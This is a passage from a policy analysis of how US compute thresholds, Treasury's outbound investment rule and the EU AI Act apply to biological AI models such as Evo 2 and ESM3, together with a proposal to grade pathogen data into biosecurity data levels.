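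| Notification, AI systems in general | 10^23, 10^24 or 10^25 | 10^23 |

The department argued that powerful general models could help with weapons, cyberattacks and military decisions. It gave a narrower reason for covering biological models, which it said could enable "biotechnology applications of concern, including for the design of biological weapons". It did not explain why this danger should begin at 10^23 or 10^24 FLOP. It also asked whether the biological threshold should trigger a notification instead of a ban, but the final rule kept the ban.

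As the US Treasury Department's *Additional Information on Final Regulations Implementing Outbound Investment Executive Order (E.O. 14105)* (2024) sets out, the final thresholds work together as follows:

| Training compute | AI system in general | Primarily biological data |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^23 FLOP | No duty based on compute | No duty based on compute |
| 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP | Notify | Notify |
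| 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP | Notify | Banned |
| Above 10^25 FLOP | Banned | Banned |

The type of data therefore changes the result only between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. (Separate provisions cover systems for military, surveillance and some other uses, regardless of compute.) Under Executive Order 14110, the type of data mattered from 10^23 to 10^26 FLOP.

Treasury also asked in its proposal whether the rule should account for "specialized AI models trained on high-quality data", which might need less compute to become dangerous. The final thresholds do not include data quality. A developer that halves its dataset by keeping only the best protein sequences also halves the compute needed for one pass through the data, which makes the ban less likely to apply.

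One commenter on the proposal wanted medical AI excluded, and another worried about American cooperation with China in sectors such as healthcare. The US Treasury Department kept the broad definition of an AI system and rejected exemptions by sector, because systems above 10^23 FLOP could contribute to military or intelligence capabilities whatever their intended market. A Chinese company that designs proteins only for new medicines therefore gets no exemption.

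### Biological models and the two thresholds

Larger biological models have appeared since Epoch's study. In February 2025 the Arc Institute, a non-profit laboratory in California, released Evo 2, a DNA model with one token per letter. The larger version has 40 billion parameters and 9.3 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

The formula is approximate for Evo 2 because the model is not an ordinary transformer. For a smaller version with 7 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion training tokens, the formula gives almost exactly 10^23 FLOP.

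| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^23 (executive order)? | Above 10^24 (Treasury)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM2-15B, proteins | Between 10^22 and 10^23 | No | No |
| Evo 2, 7 billion parameters, DNA | About 1.0 × 10^23 | Too close to tell | No |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B, proteins | About 6 × 10^23 | Yes | No |
| ESM3, largest version, proteins | 1.07 × 10^24 | Yes | Yes, by 7 per cent |
| Evo 2, 40 billion parameters, DNA | About 2.2 × 10^24 | Yes | Yes |

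The table compares the models' compute with the thresholds in the rules, but it does not show whether the rules covered the models. Evo 2 came out a month after Trump revoked the reporting duty, and Treasury's rule would not cover an investment in its developer, which is American. The one Chinese model, xTrimoPGLM-100B, exceeded the reporting threshold, but an order addressed to American industry could hardly have required its developers to report. Under Treasury's rule, an American investor in BioMap would have to notify the department if the company is still responsible for the model.

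Even that classification depends on how compute is calculated. Epoch AI reports that the developers used 768 A100 chips from 18 January to 30 June 2023. At 50 per cent utilisation, the figure that the European Commission assumes, 163 days on those chips would give about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. This is nearly three times the result from parameters and tokens, and above Treasury's threshold for a ban. The token method is probably closer to the truth, since utilisation can be well below 50 per cent and the chips may sometimes have been idle. But an investor who knew only the number of chips and the dates would have classified the model wrongly. The developers were still training the model at the end of June, so its final compute may be higher than either version of Epoch's data suggests.

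Growth has been slower than Epoch's estimate implied. If the compute record had kept rising eightfold a year from xTrimoPGLM-100B, it would have passed 10^25 FLOP by early 2025. Evo 2 used less than four times as much compute as xTrimoPGLM-100B. Treasury's biological threshold therefore still separates the very largest models from the rest, whereas most new models would soon have exceeded it if growth had been faster.

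### Models built from other models

Treasury's thresholds apply to the total compute behind an AI system. If a developer combines several trained models, the US Treasury Department adds up the compute for training each of them and for joining them. If one model learns from another, the compute of both counts. (The European Commission leaves out the compute of the parent model in this case.)

Suppose a company combines a protein model and a text model, each trained with 6 × 10^23 FLOP, so that users can describe the protein they want in ordinary language. The combined training compute is at least 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is enough for a ban if the combined model's data is primarily biological, even though neither model used enough compute to be banned on its own.

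The rule has a stranger effect on a small company that adapts a large model. A Chinese start-up could download the larger version of Evo 2, which is open to anyone, fine-tune it to design enzymes, and sell access to the result. If the fine-tuning took 10^21 FLOP, the chips would cost about $700 at Heim and Koessler's rental price. Treasury counts a "substantive" modification as development, including one that repurposes a model or improves its performance. The adapted system's total would therefore be about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, and an American could not invest in the start-up, even though it contributed less than a thousandth of the compute. Under the EU's one-third rule for modifications, the start-up would not take on a developer's duties.

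Companies that fine-tune someone else's model strictly for their own "internal, non-commercial use" are exempt. A drug company that uses a fine-tuned Evo 2 only in its own laboratories is using it internally, but it is less clear that this use is non-commercial, because the company hopes to sell the drugs it develops.

### What "primarily" measures

The executive order defined floating-point operations, "omics" and watermarking, but neither "primarily" nor "biological sequence data". Treasury took over the phrase without defining it.

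"Primarily" refers to a share, and a share needs a unit. Take a model with 100 billion parameters, trained once on 1.2 trillion letters of DNA and 1 trillion tokens of English text. Each DNA letter is one token, and a text token has four letters on average. Training takes:

6 × 10^11 × (2.2 × 10^12) ≈ 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is above both biological thresholds and below both general ones, so everything depends on the share of biological data.

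| What is counted | Biological share |
|---|---|
| Tokens | 55% |
| Training tokens, if the developer uses the text twice and the DNA once | 38% |
| Letters | 23% |
| Bytes, with each DNA letter stored in 2 bits and each text letter in 8 | 7% |

If the data is counted in tokens, the developer would have had to report under the executive order, and Treasury would ban an American investment. If the same files are counted in letters, the developer would not have had to report, and the investor would only have to notify Treasury.

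The developer could also change the share by using a different tokeniser. A tokeniser that grouped the DNA letters in sixes would turn the 1.2 trillion letters into 200 billion tokens, or 17 per cent of the total. Compute would also fall, to about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which is too low for Treasury's biological threshold to apply.

Counting tokens best measures how much of the training went into biology, since each token takes roughly the same amount of compute. Counting letters better measures how much material the developer collected. Treasury's reasons for its threshold concern what a model can do, which favours counting tokens, but an investor can't be sure that a court would agree.

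"Primarily" may not even mean more than half. In a 1966 tax case about land held "primarily for sale", the US Supreme Court read the word as "of first importance" or "principally". Under that definition, a dataset with 40 per cent DNA, 30 per cent text and 30 per cent images might be primarily biological. Epoch assumes that biological data must be the majority.

The grammar of Treasury's rule allows another interpretation. A table in the law firm Pillsbury's *Prohibited and Notifiable Transactions* gives the biological threshold as 10^24 operations "using primarily biological sequence data", a phrase that could describe the operations and not the model's whole dataset. Suppose a developer uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model on text and then 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train it on DNA. Only 29 per cent of the operations used biological data, but those operations alone exceed 10^24. This interpretation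 fits less well with the wording of Treasury's own summary, "trained using primarily biological sequence data and a quantity of computing power".

A similar problem arises with fine-tuning. Epoch mentions a version of the language model LLaMA-7B that was fine-tuned on instructions about proteins. The fine-tuning data is largely about biology, but the model's training data overall is mostly ordinary text. Treasury's practice of adding up compute suggests considering all of the training, as Epoch did when it classified this model as not primarily biological.

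The term "biological sequence data" is also imprecise. DNA, RNA and protein sequences clearly count. A protein's three-dimensional structure is a set of coordinates, but some developers convert structures into strings of tokens and train on them alongside the sequences. Written descriptions of a protein's function are biological data but not sequences. The White House used broader terms elsewhere in the order, such as "biological data" and data from "omics studies", so it presumably chose the narrower phrase in section 4.2(b) deliberately. If so, a developer could train a model mostly on structures and descriptions, and the lower threshold would not apply.

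### General models that contain biological data

A model can be trained on a lot of biological data without being trained primarily on it. Epoch AI gives the example of Galactica-120B, a language model for science trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. Its training data included large collections of protein and gene sequences, but most of it was text, so Epoch concluded that the lower threshold probably did not apply.

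Epoch estimated that public databases held about 7 billion protein sequences, after a rough correction for overlaps. At an average of 200 amino acids per sequence and one token per amino acid, that is 1.4 trillion tokens. A general model trained with 10^25 FLOP would typically have about 10 trillion training tokens, so it could include every known protein sequence as 14 per cent of its data and remain far below the general reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

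Such a model would use about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP on protein sequences, which is 14 times the threshold for a purely biological model and more than twice the entire training compute of xTrimoPGLM-100B. Epoch's claim that it might match smaller biological models is a conjecture, because the general model also has to learn everything else. Even if the claim is wrong, there is a regulatory gap, because the order required a report for a biological model trained with 10^23 FLOP but not for a general model that used 14 times as much compute on biological data.

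Datasets have grown since then, so biological data can more easily stay in the minority. If all 1.4 trillion protein tokens were added to the 32 trillion tokens that DeepSeek reports for its V4 models, they would make up about 4 per cent of the total. If the 9.3 trillion DNA tokens used for Evo 2 were added instead, they would still make up less than a quarter.

Under the executive order, a developer could also have avoided the lower threshold deliberately. For a model the size of xTrimoPGLM-100B, trained on 1 trillion protein tokens, adding 1.1 trillion tokens of ordinary text would have made the proteins a minority of the data and raised the applicable threshold from 10^23 to 10^26 FLOP. The extra training would have taken 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP and cost about $460,000 at Heim and Koessler's price for compute. The text might even have made the model more useful by letting people give it instructions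 in words.

The gap is smaller in Treasury's rule, where the general threshold is only ten times the biological one. The ban doesn't cover a Chinese model trained with between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP if a large minority of its training data is biological, but the investor must still notify the department. Above 10^25 FLOP, the ban applies regardless of the data.

A regulator could close the gap by counting only the compute spent on biological tokens:

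C(bio) ≈ 6 × P × D(bio)

If the threshold counted only the compute used to train on biological sequence data, adding text would not affect whether a model met it, and regulators would not have to define "primarily". The hypothetical model trained on DNA and English text would come to 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, above the executive order's biological threshold and below Treasury's. The result would still depend on the tokeniser, and the regulator would have to define biological sequence data. The rule would also cover more general-purpose models. At a threshold of 10^23 FLOP, a 10^25 FLOP model would qualify once 1 per cent of its tokens were biological, so developers of ordinary chatbots would have to search their training data for sequences.

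### What an investor must find out

Treasury told investors that it had no plans to publish a list of the Chinese companies covered. It also doesn't review deals case by case, so American investors have to classify each deal themselves. Under the rule, investors "know" a fact if they are aware of it, are aware that it is highly probable, or could have discovered it through "a reasonable and diligent inquiry".

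The US Treasury Department looks at all the circumstances to decide whether an inquiry was good enough. These include whether the investor questioned the company, sought assurances in the contract, and compared the answers with public information and commercial databases. It refused to say exactly which questions would be sufficient. For a biological model, an investor would need at least:

- the number of parameters, or the chips used and for how long
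- the number of training tokens at each stage, by type of data
- the average number of letters per token for each type
- any outside models that the company built on, and their training compute

Few companies publish all this information. DeepSeek disclosed one rounded total for its V4 models, and a start-up may not know how much compute was used to train a model it downloaded. If an investor makes a proper inquiry and cannot find out a relevant fact, the deal is not covered at that point. But if the investor later learns that the model was above a threshold, it has 30 days to notify the Treasury.

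This standard protects an investor that doesn't know the facts much more than one that knows them but is unsure what the rule means. An investor in the company with the DNA and English model could have exact figures for tokens and letters and still not know whether the deal was illegal. A contractual promise that the company has no "primarily biological" model would not help much, because the company may make it in good faith after counting letters. The safer course is to ask for the figures and treat the deal as banned if most of the data is biological by any reasonable unit.

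When Treasury issued the rule, the maximum civil penalty for a violation was $368,136 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Treasury can also force the investor to sell its stake, and deliberate violations can lead to criminal prosecution. The rule exempts purchases of publicly traded shares and passive investments of up to $2 million in a fund. In practice, it matters most to venture capital funds and companies setting up joint ventures.

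The executive order applied even to companies that only intended to develop a large model, whereas Treasury generally looks at what the Chinese company is doing at the time of the deal. A plan to train a larger model next year therefore does not normally count. It does count for a new joint venture, or if the company raises the money specifically to train the model and the deal is a way around the rule.

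### Is compute a good guide to biological risk?

Critics object that the dangers of a biological model depend on what it has learned and what it can do, which compute does not measure. In UniProtKB, a large protein database, 97 per cent of entries come from cellular organisms such as animals, plants and bacteria, and only 2 per cent come from viruses, some of which are known to cause disease. A model trained only on plant proteins reaches the thresholds with the same amount of compute as one trained on the most dangerous viruses. The developers of Evo 2 left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, but this would not change how either rule applies to the model. Some researchers have therefore proposed controls on the dangerous data itself.

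A model can design working viruses with far less compute than either rule covers. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that they had used fine-tuned versions of Evo 1 and Evo 2 to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the designs worked in the laboratory. Evo 1 has 7 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which took roughly 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, an eighth of the lower threshold in the executive order. These viruses cannot infect people, and the researchers started from a well-known natural one, so the result is a long way from a biological weapon.

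The best defence of the thresholds is that regulators can use them as a first filter, before there is a finished model to test. The White House also meant them to work alongside better tools. It gave the Energy Department 270 days to develop a plan for evaluating AI models, including for biological threats, and expected the Commerce Department to revise the thresholds regularly. The thresholds catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. Evo 1 suggests that dangerous models could be trained with well under 10^23 FLOP.

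False alarms matter more when the consequences are harsher. Under the executive order, the developer of a harmless plant model would have had some paperwork. Until official guidance appeared, it would only have had to describe any tests for biological weapons it had already done, not carry out new ones. Under Treasury's rule, the same developer in China would be off limits to American investors, apart from exempt deals such as purchases of publicly traded shares. A higher threshold makes sense for the harsher measure, and Treasury's 10^24 is at least a step in that direction.

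A second complaint is that a threshold of 10^23 FLOP covers models trained by university laboratories. Heim and Koessler put the chip cost of such a training run at about $70,000, which a well-funded research group can afford, and Epoch found that universities as well as companies were training the leading biological models. Section 4.2(a) of the order partly answers this complaint, because it required reports on models from "companies" but reports on large computing clusters from "companies, individuals, or other organizations or entities". A university would therefore arguably not have had to report a model unless it trained the model with a company.

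If universities are exempt, the rule misses models that may be just as dangerous as those it covers. Epoch also found that the vast majority of developers of biological models let anyone download the code and parameters. For those models, a report on how the developer keeps the parameters secure would have been of little use.

### The investment rule after the COINS Act

Congress has since given Treasury's programme its own statute. Trump signed the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (COINS Act) on 18 December 2025 as part of the annual defence bill. Treasury has 450 days to issue regulations under the Act, according to White & Case's *NDAA for FY 2026 and the impending changes*. Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025) puts the deadline at 13 March 2027.

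The existing rule, with its threshold of 10^24 FLOP for biological data, remains in force until the new regulations take effect. Baker McKenzie's *President Trump Signs COINS Act Codifying and Expanding Outbound Investment Regulations* (2026) notes that Treasury has reminded investors to keep complying with it in full. The main change so far is to the rule's legal basis, which had been the emergency powers that Biden invoked in 2023. HSF Kramer's *Codifying the Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026) explains that the rule now has the express support of a statute. Ending the investment programme altogether would now take an act of Congress, whereas a president could revoke Executive Order 14110 without one.

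The new law covers other countries besides China. It also adds high-performance computing and hypersonic systems to the list of technologies, which still includes AI systems, according to Pillsbury's *FY2026 NDAA Statutory Framework Outbound Investment Restrictions*. Treasury's new regulations may "amend, terminate, supersede, revoke, or streamline" the current ones, under the statute quoted in Covington's *FY26 NDAA Outbound Investment Provisions Overview* (2025). The department must first publish a draft and invite comments, so investors and developers can ask what "primarily" means. One sentence would be enough to define it, for instance that biological data must make up more than half of all training tokens, counted across every stage and every component model.

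## ESM3, a biological model under the EU Act

Unlike the two US rules, the EU AI Act has no lower compute threshold for biological models. The developer of a protein model has duties under the rules for general-purpose models only if the model meets the same tests as a chatbot. ESM3, from the American company EvolutionaryScale, is a good test case because its developers have published its size, data and compute.

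### What ESM3 does

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. ESM3 works with a protein's sequence, structure and function together. Hayes, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, describe how they turned each into tokens. Each amino acid has one token for its place in the sequence and another for the shape of the chain around it, and keywords describe the protein's function. The model was trained to fill in tokens hidden at random. A user can therefore supply any part of a protein's description and ask for the rest, for instance a sequence that would fold into a given shape.

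In one test, ESM3 designed a fluorescent protein that glowed brightly in the laboratory, although its sequence was only 58 per cent identical to that of the closest known fluorescent protein. Hayes and colleagues estimate that more than 500 million years of evolution separate natural fluorescent proteins that differ this much.

The developers started with 2.78 billion natural proteins and added predicted structures and synthetic sequences, which brought the dataset to 771 billion unique tokens. About 63 per cent of the tokens represent sequences, and the rest represent structure or function. ESM3 has versions with 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters.

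### Which version took 10^24 FLOP

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present but should. The paper focuses on a 1.4-billion-parameter version that anyone can download for research, because a malicious user could copy it and run it privately. EvolutionaryScale offers the two larger models only through its own online service, which has safety filters.

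They also write that the smallest model took 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to train, more than ten times the European Commission's threshold for a general-purpose model. This is a mistake. Hayes and colleagues give that figure for ESM3 "at its largest scale", with 98 billion parameters. The formula C ≈ 6 × P × D confirms that it can't belong to the smallest model, which would need far less compute for one pass through the whole dataset:

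6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (7.71 × 10^11) ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP

The small model would have needed about 165 passes to reach 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP. The large one gets there with 1.8 trillion training tokens, or between two and three passes. In fact the developers trained the open version on fewer than 771 billion tokens, so its compute was lower still:

| Version of ESM3 | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of the 10^23 threshold |
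|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters, open | About 320 billion | 2.7 × 10^21 | 3% |
| 7 billion parameters | About 550 billion | 2.5 × 10^22 | 25% |
| 98 billion parameters | About 1.8 trillion | 1.07 × 10^24 | 1,070% |

Qureshi and colleagues attribute ESM3's exclusion to the Commission's language condition. That may be right for the largest model, but the open version also fails the compute condition. Without the language condition, the Commission's criterion would cover the largest model, which already has safety filters, but still exclude the open version, which anyone can download.

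The correction doesn't affect their argument from recital 98, because the recital relies on the number of parameters, not compute. The open version has 1.4 billion parameters and used self-supervised training, so it arguably has the "significant generality" that the Act requires. It is less clear that its 320 billion training tokens are "a large amount of data", since the developers trained the largest ESM3 on more than five times as many.

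### Whether proteins are a language

The largest ESM3 model easily meets the compute requirement in the Commission's criterion. The criterion also requires a model to generate language, or images or video from text, and ESM3 generates proteins. Qureshi and colleagues think ESM3 fails this second requirement because the guidelines mention speech as a form of language, which suggests that "language" means human language.

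Hopkins (2025), in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law*, argues that the AI Office could solve the problem with a clarification. The guidelines don't require the language to be human, and ESM3 processes and generates amino acid sequences much as ChatGPT processes and generates English. Ruiz Serra, Fortuna and colleagues (2026) make a similar comparison in *Artificial Intelligence for Biology*, a report from the Commission's own Joint Research Centre that uses the phrase "language of life" and describes amino acids as an alphabet. The guidelines also count computer code as text, so they don't limit language to what people speak.

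Still, this would be a stretch. Players can also write down a chess game in letters and numbers, yet the Commission uses chess models as an example of what falls outside the criterion. The Commission singled out language because a model can do a wide range of things with it, and a protein sequence lacks that range because it can't express, for example, a recipe or a court judgment.

Qureshi and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they write that ESM3 receives no human language at any stage, since users can prompt it with keywords for a protein's function. But processing a few keywords is a much more limited ability than generating language.

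The condition also has an odd effect on mixed models. If EvolutionaryScale trained the largest ESM3 further on English text until it could converse about proteins and other subjects, the model would meet the criterion even if it had become no better at designing proteins. Under the US thresholds, adding enough text could instead take a model out of the stricter category.

### The exception in paragraph 20

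ESM3 could still qualify as an exception if it is general enough and performs a wide range of distinct tasks. It can invent new proteins, predict a protein's structure, find a sequence for a given structure, identify functions and improve existing designs. A biologist might well call these distinct tasks, though most other people would see them all as protein work. The Act does not specify whether generality within one field is enough.

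Hopkins points out that the Commission accepts some image generators as general-purpose, even though they do less than language models, because their output serves many purposes. This is a good argument for classifying ESM3 as general-purpose too, since its proteins could be used in medicines, industrial enzymes or laboratory tools. She also argues that narrow biological models should qualify if people can combine them into more capable systems. This argument is weaker, because the Act lists suitability for other products as a separate condition, and almost any model's output can be fed into another program.

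One of the Commission's examples of an excluded model simulates "weather patterns or physical systems", and Qureshi and colleagues consider this a close match for ESM3. But the Commission excludes such a model if it can only perform a narrow set of tasks, and whether that is true of ESM3 is disputed.

The word "exceptionally" is a bigger obstacle. The Commission's decision on ESM3 would presumably also apply to Evo 2, and perhaps to other biological models that Qureshi and colleagues mention, such as AlphaFold. An exception that covers a whole class of models would look like a new rule. Hopkins would prefer a rule, because judging models one at a time could produce inconsistent decisions and leave out models that nobody brings to the AI Office.

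### Biological sequences in Annex XIII

General-purpose status alone would do little to prevent misuse of ESM3. EvolutionaryScale would have to publish a summary of its training data, for example, but it has already disclosed how much data it used. The duty to assess and reduce risks such as help with biological weapons applies only to models with systemic risk. The largest ESM3 used about a ninth of the 10^25 FLOP at which the Act presumes systemic risk, so the duty would apply only if the Commission designated the model under Annex XIII.

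Dataset size, in point (b) of the annex, would not help the case much. ESM3's 771 billion unique tokens are about a fortieth of the total DeepSeek reports for its V4 models. The type of data is more promising, because point (d) gives biological sequences as an example of the specific inputs and outputs the Commission must consider. Qureshi and colleagues take this as a sign that the legislators had biological risks in mind. Recital 110 also mentions ways AI could lower barriers to developing weapons.

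Annex XIII applies only to models that are already general-purpose. Biological sequences can count towards a designation, but a model that produces nothing else may never be considered for one. Qureshi and colleagues build on *Biological Tools and the EU AI Act*, a January 2025 report by Moulange, Nelson and Wünn, which they say concluded that the Act has trouble accommodating specialised foundation models. The report came out six months before the guidelines, so the Act's own definition had already created the problem, and the language condition made it worse.

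The legislators may have intended this result. The reference to biological sequences still has a purpose if it applies only to general models that also handle DNA or proteins, like the science model Galactica-120B. Recital 99 lists text, audio, images and video as typical outputs of a general-purpose model. If the legislators wrote these rules for general models, the Commission can't extend them to specialised models just because some of those are dangerous.

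Even if ESM3 counted as general-purpose, the Commission would still have to find its capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Qureshi and colleagues cite ESM3's standing as a frontier model for protein design. That is persuasive when ESM3 is compared with other protein models, but much less so when it is compared with the leading language models, which can do many things that ESM3 can't.

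### How much risk ESM3 adds

Qureshi and colleagues argue that ESM3 deserves stricter rules. They divide a biological attack into seven stages, from intention to release, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They acknowledge that these judgements are subjective and that they did not test them.

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), Peppin, Reuel and colleagues asked whether theories of how AI increases biological risk are sound and whether the methods for testing them are robust. They concluded that the studies available at the time did not support the popular concerns. Their conclusion applies to the evidence and models of 2024 and does not show that later models are safe.

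Part of the disagreement is about how the stages combine. According to Qureshi and colleagues, Peppin and colleagues hold that a biological tool adds meaningful risk only if it can affect the whole chain by itself. Qureshi and colleagues reply that making several stages easier also raises the chance of success. If an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of success at each of seven independent stages, the overall chance is 0.8 per cent. Raising the chance at four of them to 60 per cent doubles the total to 1.6 per cent. But if another stage, such as the laboratory work, is nearly impossible for the attacker, the total stays close to zero even if software makes the other stages easier. Qureshi and colleagues concede that their model simplifies such practical barriers, which remain significant.

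Peppin and colleagues recommend directing attention towards models built or fine-tuned for biology, such as ESM3, rather than towards all general-purpose models. The AI Act does nearly the opposite. Anyone who cites them against regulating ESM3 should also explain why the Act's duties on biological risk should fall on chatbots.

The developers also left some data out when they trained the open version, which made its predictions about viral proteins much worse but had little effect on its other abilities. This reduces but does not remove the concern about open access, since users can train a downloaded model further.

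If the Commission designated ESM3, the developer would have to evaluate its risks, and it isn't clear how. Ruiz Serra and colleagues surveyed 480 biological AI models and found that the AI Act presupposes evaluation frameworks for biological foundation models that do not yet exist. This is a practical objection to designating ESM3 now, but also a reason to develop the frameworks, because without them both the sceptics' and the alarmists' claims are hard to check.

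### Remedies within the Act

Qureshi and colleagues propose three ways to bring ESM3 under the Act. The corrected compute figures make a large difference to the second:

| Remedy | Who would have to act | Largest ESM3 | Open version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designate it under the present Act | The Commission | Possible, if the Commission accepts its generality | Possible, but harder to justify |
| Drop or widen the language condition in the guidelines | The Commission | Would meet the criterion | Would still be below the compute threshold |
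| Allow designation of models that are not general-purpose | The EU legislators | Possible | Possible |

They consider designation the easiest short-term remedy, but would prefer the Commission to revise the guidelines as well. Among other changes, they suggest a test of generality within a specialised field. Such a test would cover the open version of ESM3 only if it had a compute threshold much lower than 10^23 FLOP, or none.

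Amending the Act would be the slowest solution but also the clearest, because the Commission could then consider biological sequences without first deciding whether proteins are a language. None of the three remedies could recall copies of ESM3 that people have already downloaded, so they would do more to address future models than ESM3.

Some of those models may be open and above the compute threshold. Biohub's *ESM Cambrian* describes a later family of protein models, the largest of which has 6 billion parameters and is free to download. A model of that size would pass 10^23 FLOP if trained on about 2.8 trillion tokens, only about 1.5 times as many as the largest ESM3 model used.

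### Export controls and the Biotech Act

The fourth remedy is to use other EU laws. The EU requires licences to export certain "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. According to Qureshi and colleagues, the control list covers some biotechnology but no biological AI models. Adding them could restrict the export of European models, but it would not stop an American company from offering ESM3 in Europe or deal with misuse by people inside the EU.

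The Commission proposed a European Biotech Act on 16 December 2025, mainly to strengthen health biotechnology, as LexBlog reports. The proposal was still under discussion in June 2026. Ruiz Serra and colleagues describe AI measures meant to encourage the technology, for instance through guidance on using it to develop and produce medicines. The measures they describe include no duty for the developer of a model like ESM3 to assess how people could misuse it, though legislators could add one before they adopt the law.

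A second Biotech Act is at an even earlier stage. The Commission has asked for evidence, and the Centre for Future Generations' *EU Biotech Act II call for evidence submission* recommends investment in pilot plants and common data standards for industrial biotechnology.

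## Proposals to grade biological data by risk

The US thresholds are the same for a model trained on plant proteins as for one trained on human viruses, and the open version of ESM3 probably falls outside the EU's rules. Some researchers would rather control the most dangerous data, however small the model trained on it. The most detailed proposal is a scale of "biosecurity data levels" (BDL). Doni Bloomfield of Fordham University School of Law, Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University and colleagues set it out in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, published in *Science* on 5 February 2026. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) explains how the levels might work in practice.

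Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed the framework. But Bloomfield and colleagues write that the researchers endorsed only data controls in general, at a conference for the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering. They offer the levels as a way to design such controls.

### Five levels of data

A dataset's level depends on what an AI model could learn from it:

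| Level | What a model could learn | Access | Examples of safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below | Open | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus) | Managed access | Logs of who used the data, limits on bulk downloads |
| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range, in virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Accredited users | Physical security keys, watermarks to help trace leaks |
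| BDL-3 | Traits such as transmissibility and virulence, in virus families likely to infect people | Approval for each use | A secure computing environment |
| BDL-4 | Enhanced versions of such traits, in virus families likely to cause human pandemics | Screening in advance | As for BDL-3, plus fuller records and facial recognition |

The name is similar to that of laboratory biosafety levels, but the scales are separate, so BDL-3 data need not come from a biosafety level 3 laboratory.

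Only data on viruses appears above BDL-0. The genome of a virus that attacks tomatoes would be at BDL-1, because tomatoes are eukaryotes, while data on anthrax, a bacterium, would be open to everyone. Pannu's comments in an interview for *Bioinfohazards*, a March 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, help explain the focus on viruses. Pannu distinguishes anthrax, which does not spread between people and responds to antibiotics, from a new pandemic virus for which nobody has a test, treatment or vaccine.

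Levels 2 to 4 mostly concern functional data, which links a virus's genetic sequence to what the virus does, such as how easily it spreads. Producing this data takes laboratory work and expertise, so Pannu sees it as a useful place to apply controls. She guesses that about 99 per cent of biological data would stay at BDL-0 and that a few dozen laboratories at most would produce data at the top two levels. Nobody keeps a register of such datasets, so she has no count on which to base these guesses. The 99 per cent figure is at least plausible for proteins, since viruses of every kind account for only 2 per cent of the entries in UniProtKB.

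At BDL-3 and BDL-4, researchers would work in a "trusted research environment". They would send their code to the data instead of downloading the data, and staff would check the results before releasing them. Researchers already study English health records this way through the OpenSAFELY platform. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that existing environments of this kind do not involve large AI training runs, which would need far more computing power.

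A trained model can retain much of the information in its training data, so Bloomfield and colleagues would bar researchers from exporting the parameters of models trained on the most hazardous data. At the top levels, the data rules would therefore also restrict models, regardless of how much compute was used to train them.

### Who would assign the level

Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The board would write the classification rules, and a new dataset would then go through these steps:

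1. Before collecting any data, the lead researcher assigns a level, ideally with a simple tool from the board.
2. An institutional or regional committee reviews the decision by a guaranteed deadline.
3. The board itself reviews the more worrying kinds of experiment.
4. A researcher who disagrees can appeal to an independent body.

Much of this design is a reaction to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. Its committees can take months to grant access to human genetic data, and researchers have found it difficult or impossible to appeal. Many of its safety rules bind only institutions that take its grants, whereas the board's rules would cover private companies. Bloomfield and colleagues also doubt that a body that funds research can judge its risks objectively. They would still accept a first version of the rules from the NIH if Congress were slow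 to act.

They also consider existing US policy too vague because it asks scientists whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to produce a more infectious pathogen. Yet their own definitions of BDL-1 to BDL-4 all cover data "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model certain things. They present the levels as a first attempt and expect the board to replace such phrases with lists of virus families, types of data and quantities.

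Lists would still leave some decisions to judgement. Some BDL-4 data concerns variants that an experiment has shown to be more dangerous than the natural virus. A researcher who assigns the level before the experiment can't know the result, so a committee would have to reassess the dataset afterwards.

### What happens when developers leave data out

Grading biological data by risk makes sense only if the content of a dataset strongly affects what a model can do. The best evidence that it does comes from two developers who left out data on certain viruses because they wanted to release their models openly.

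EvolutionaryScale also trained a version of ESM3 with the viral data left in and gave it the same tests. The developers could therefore conclude with some confidence that the missing data caused the filtered version's weakness on viral proteins.

The developers of Evo 2 had no unfiltered version, so they compared the model's results on the excluded viruses with its results in other areas of biology. Pannu, who worked on the project, says the model's performance on tasks involving the excluded viruses was "effectively random". This is a larger effect than a modest loss of accuracy, but the comparison is weaker than one with an unfiltered version, because predictions about these viruses might be harder for any model. *The time window before biological AI spreads* describes the same poor performance in both basic sequence prediction and later tasks on human viruses. The trillions of other DNA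 letters in Evo 2's training data did not make up for the missing viral data.

Later training can restore some of what a developer removed by excluding data, which is one reason Bloomfield and colleagues also want controls on the data itself. They argue that if the most sensitive data were hard to get, developers could release models openly with less concern.

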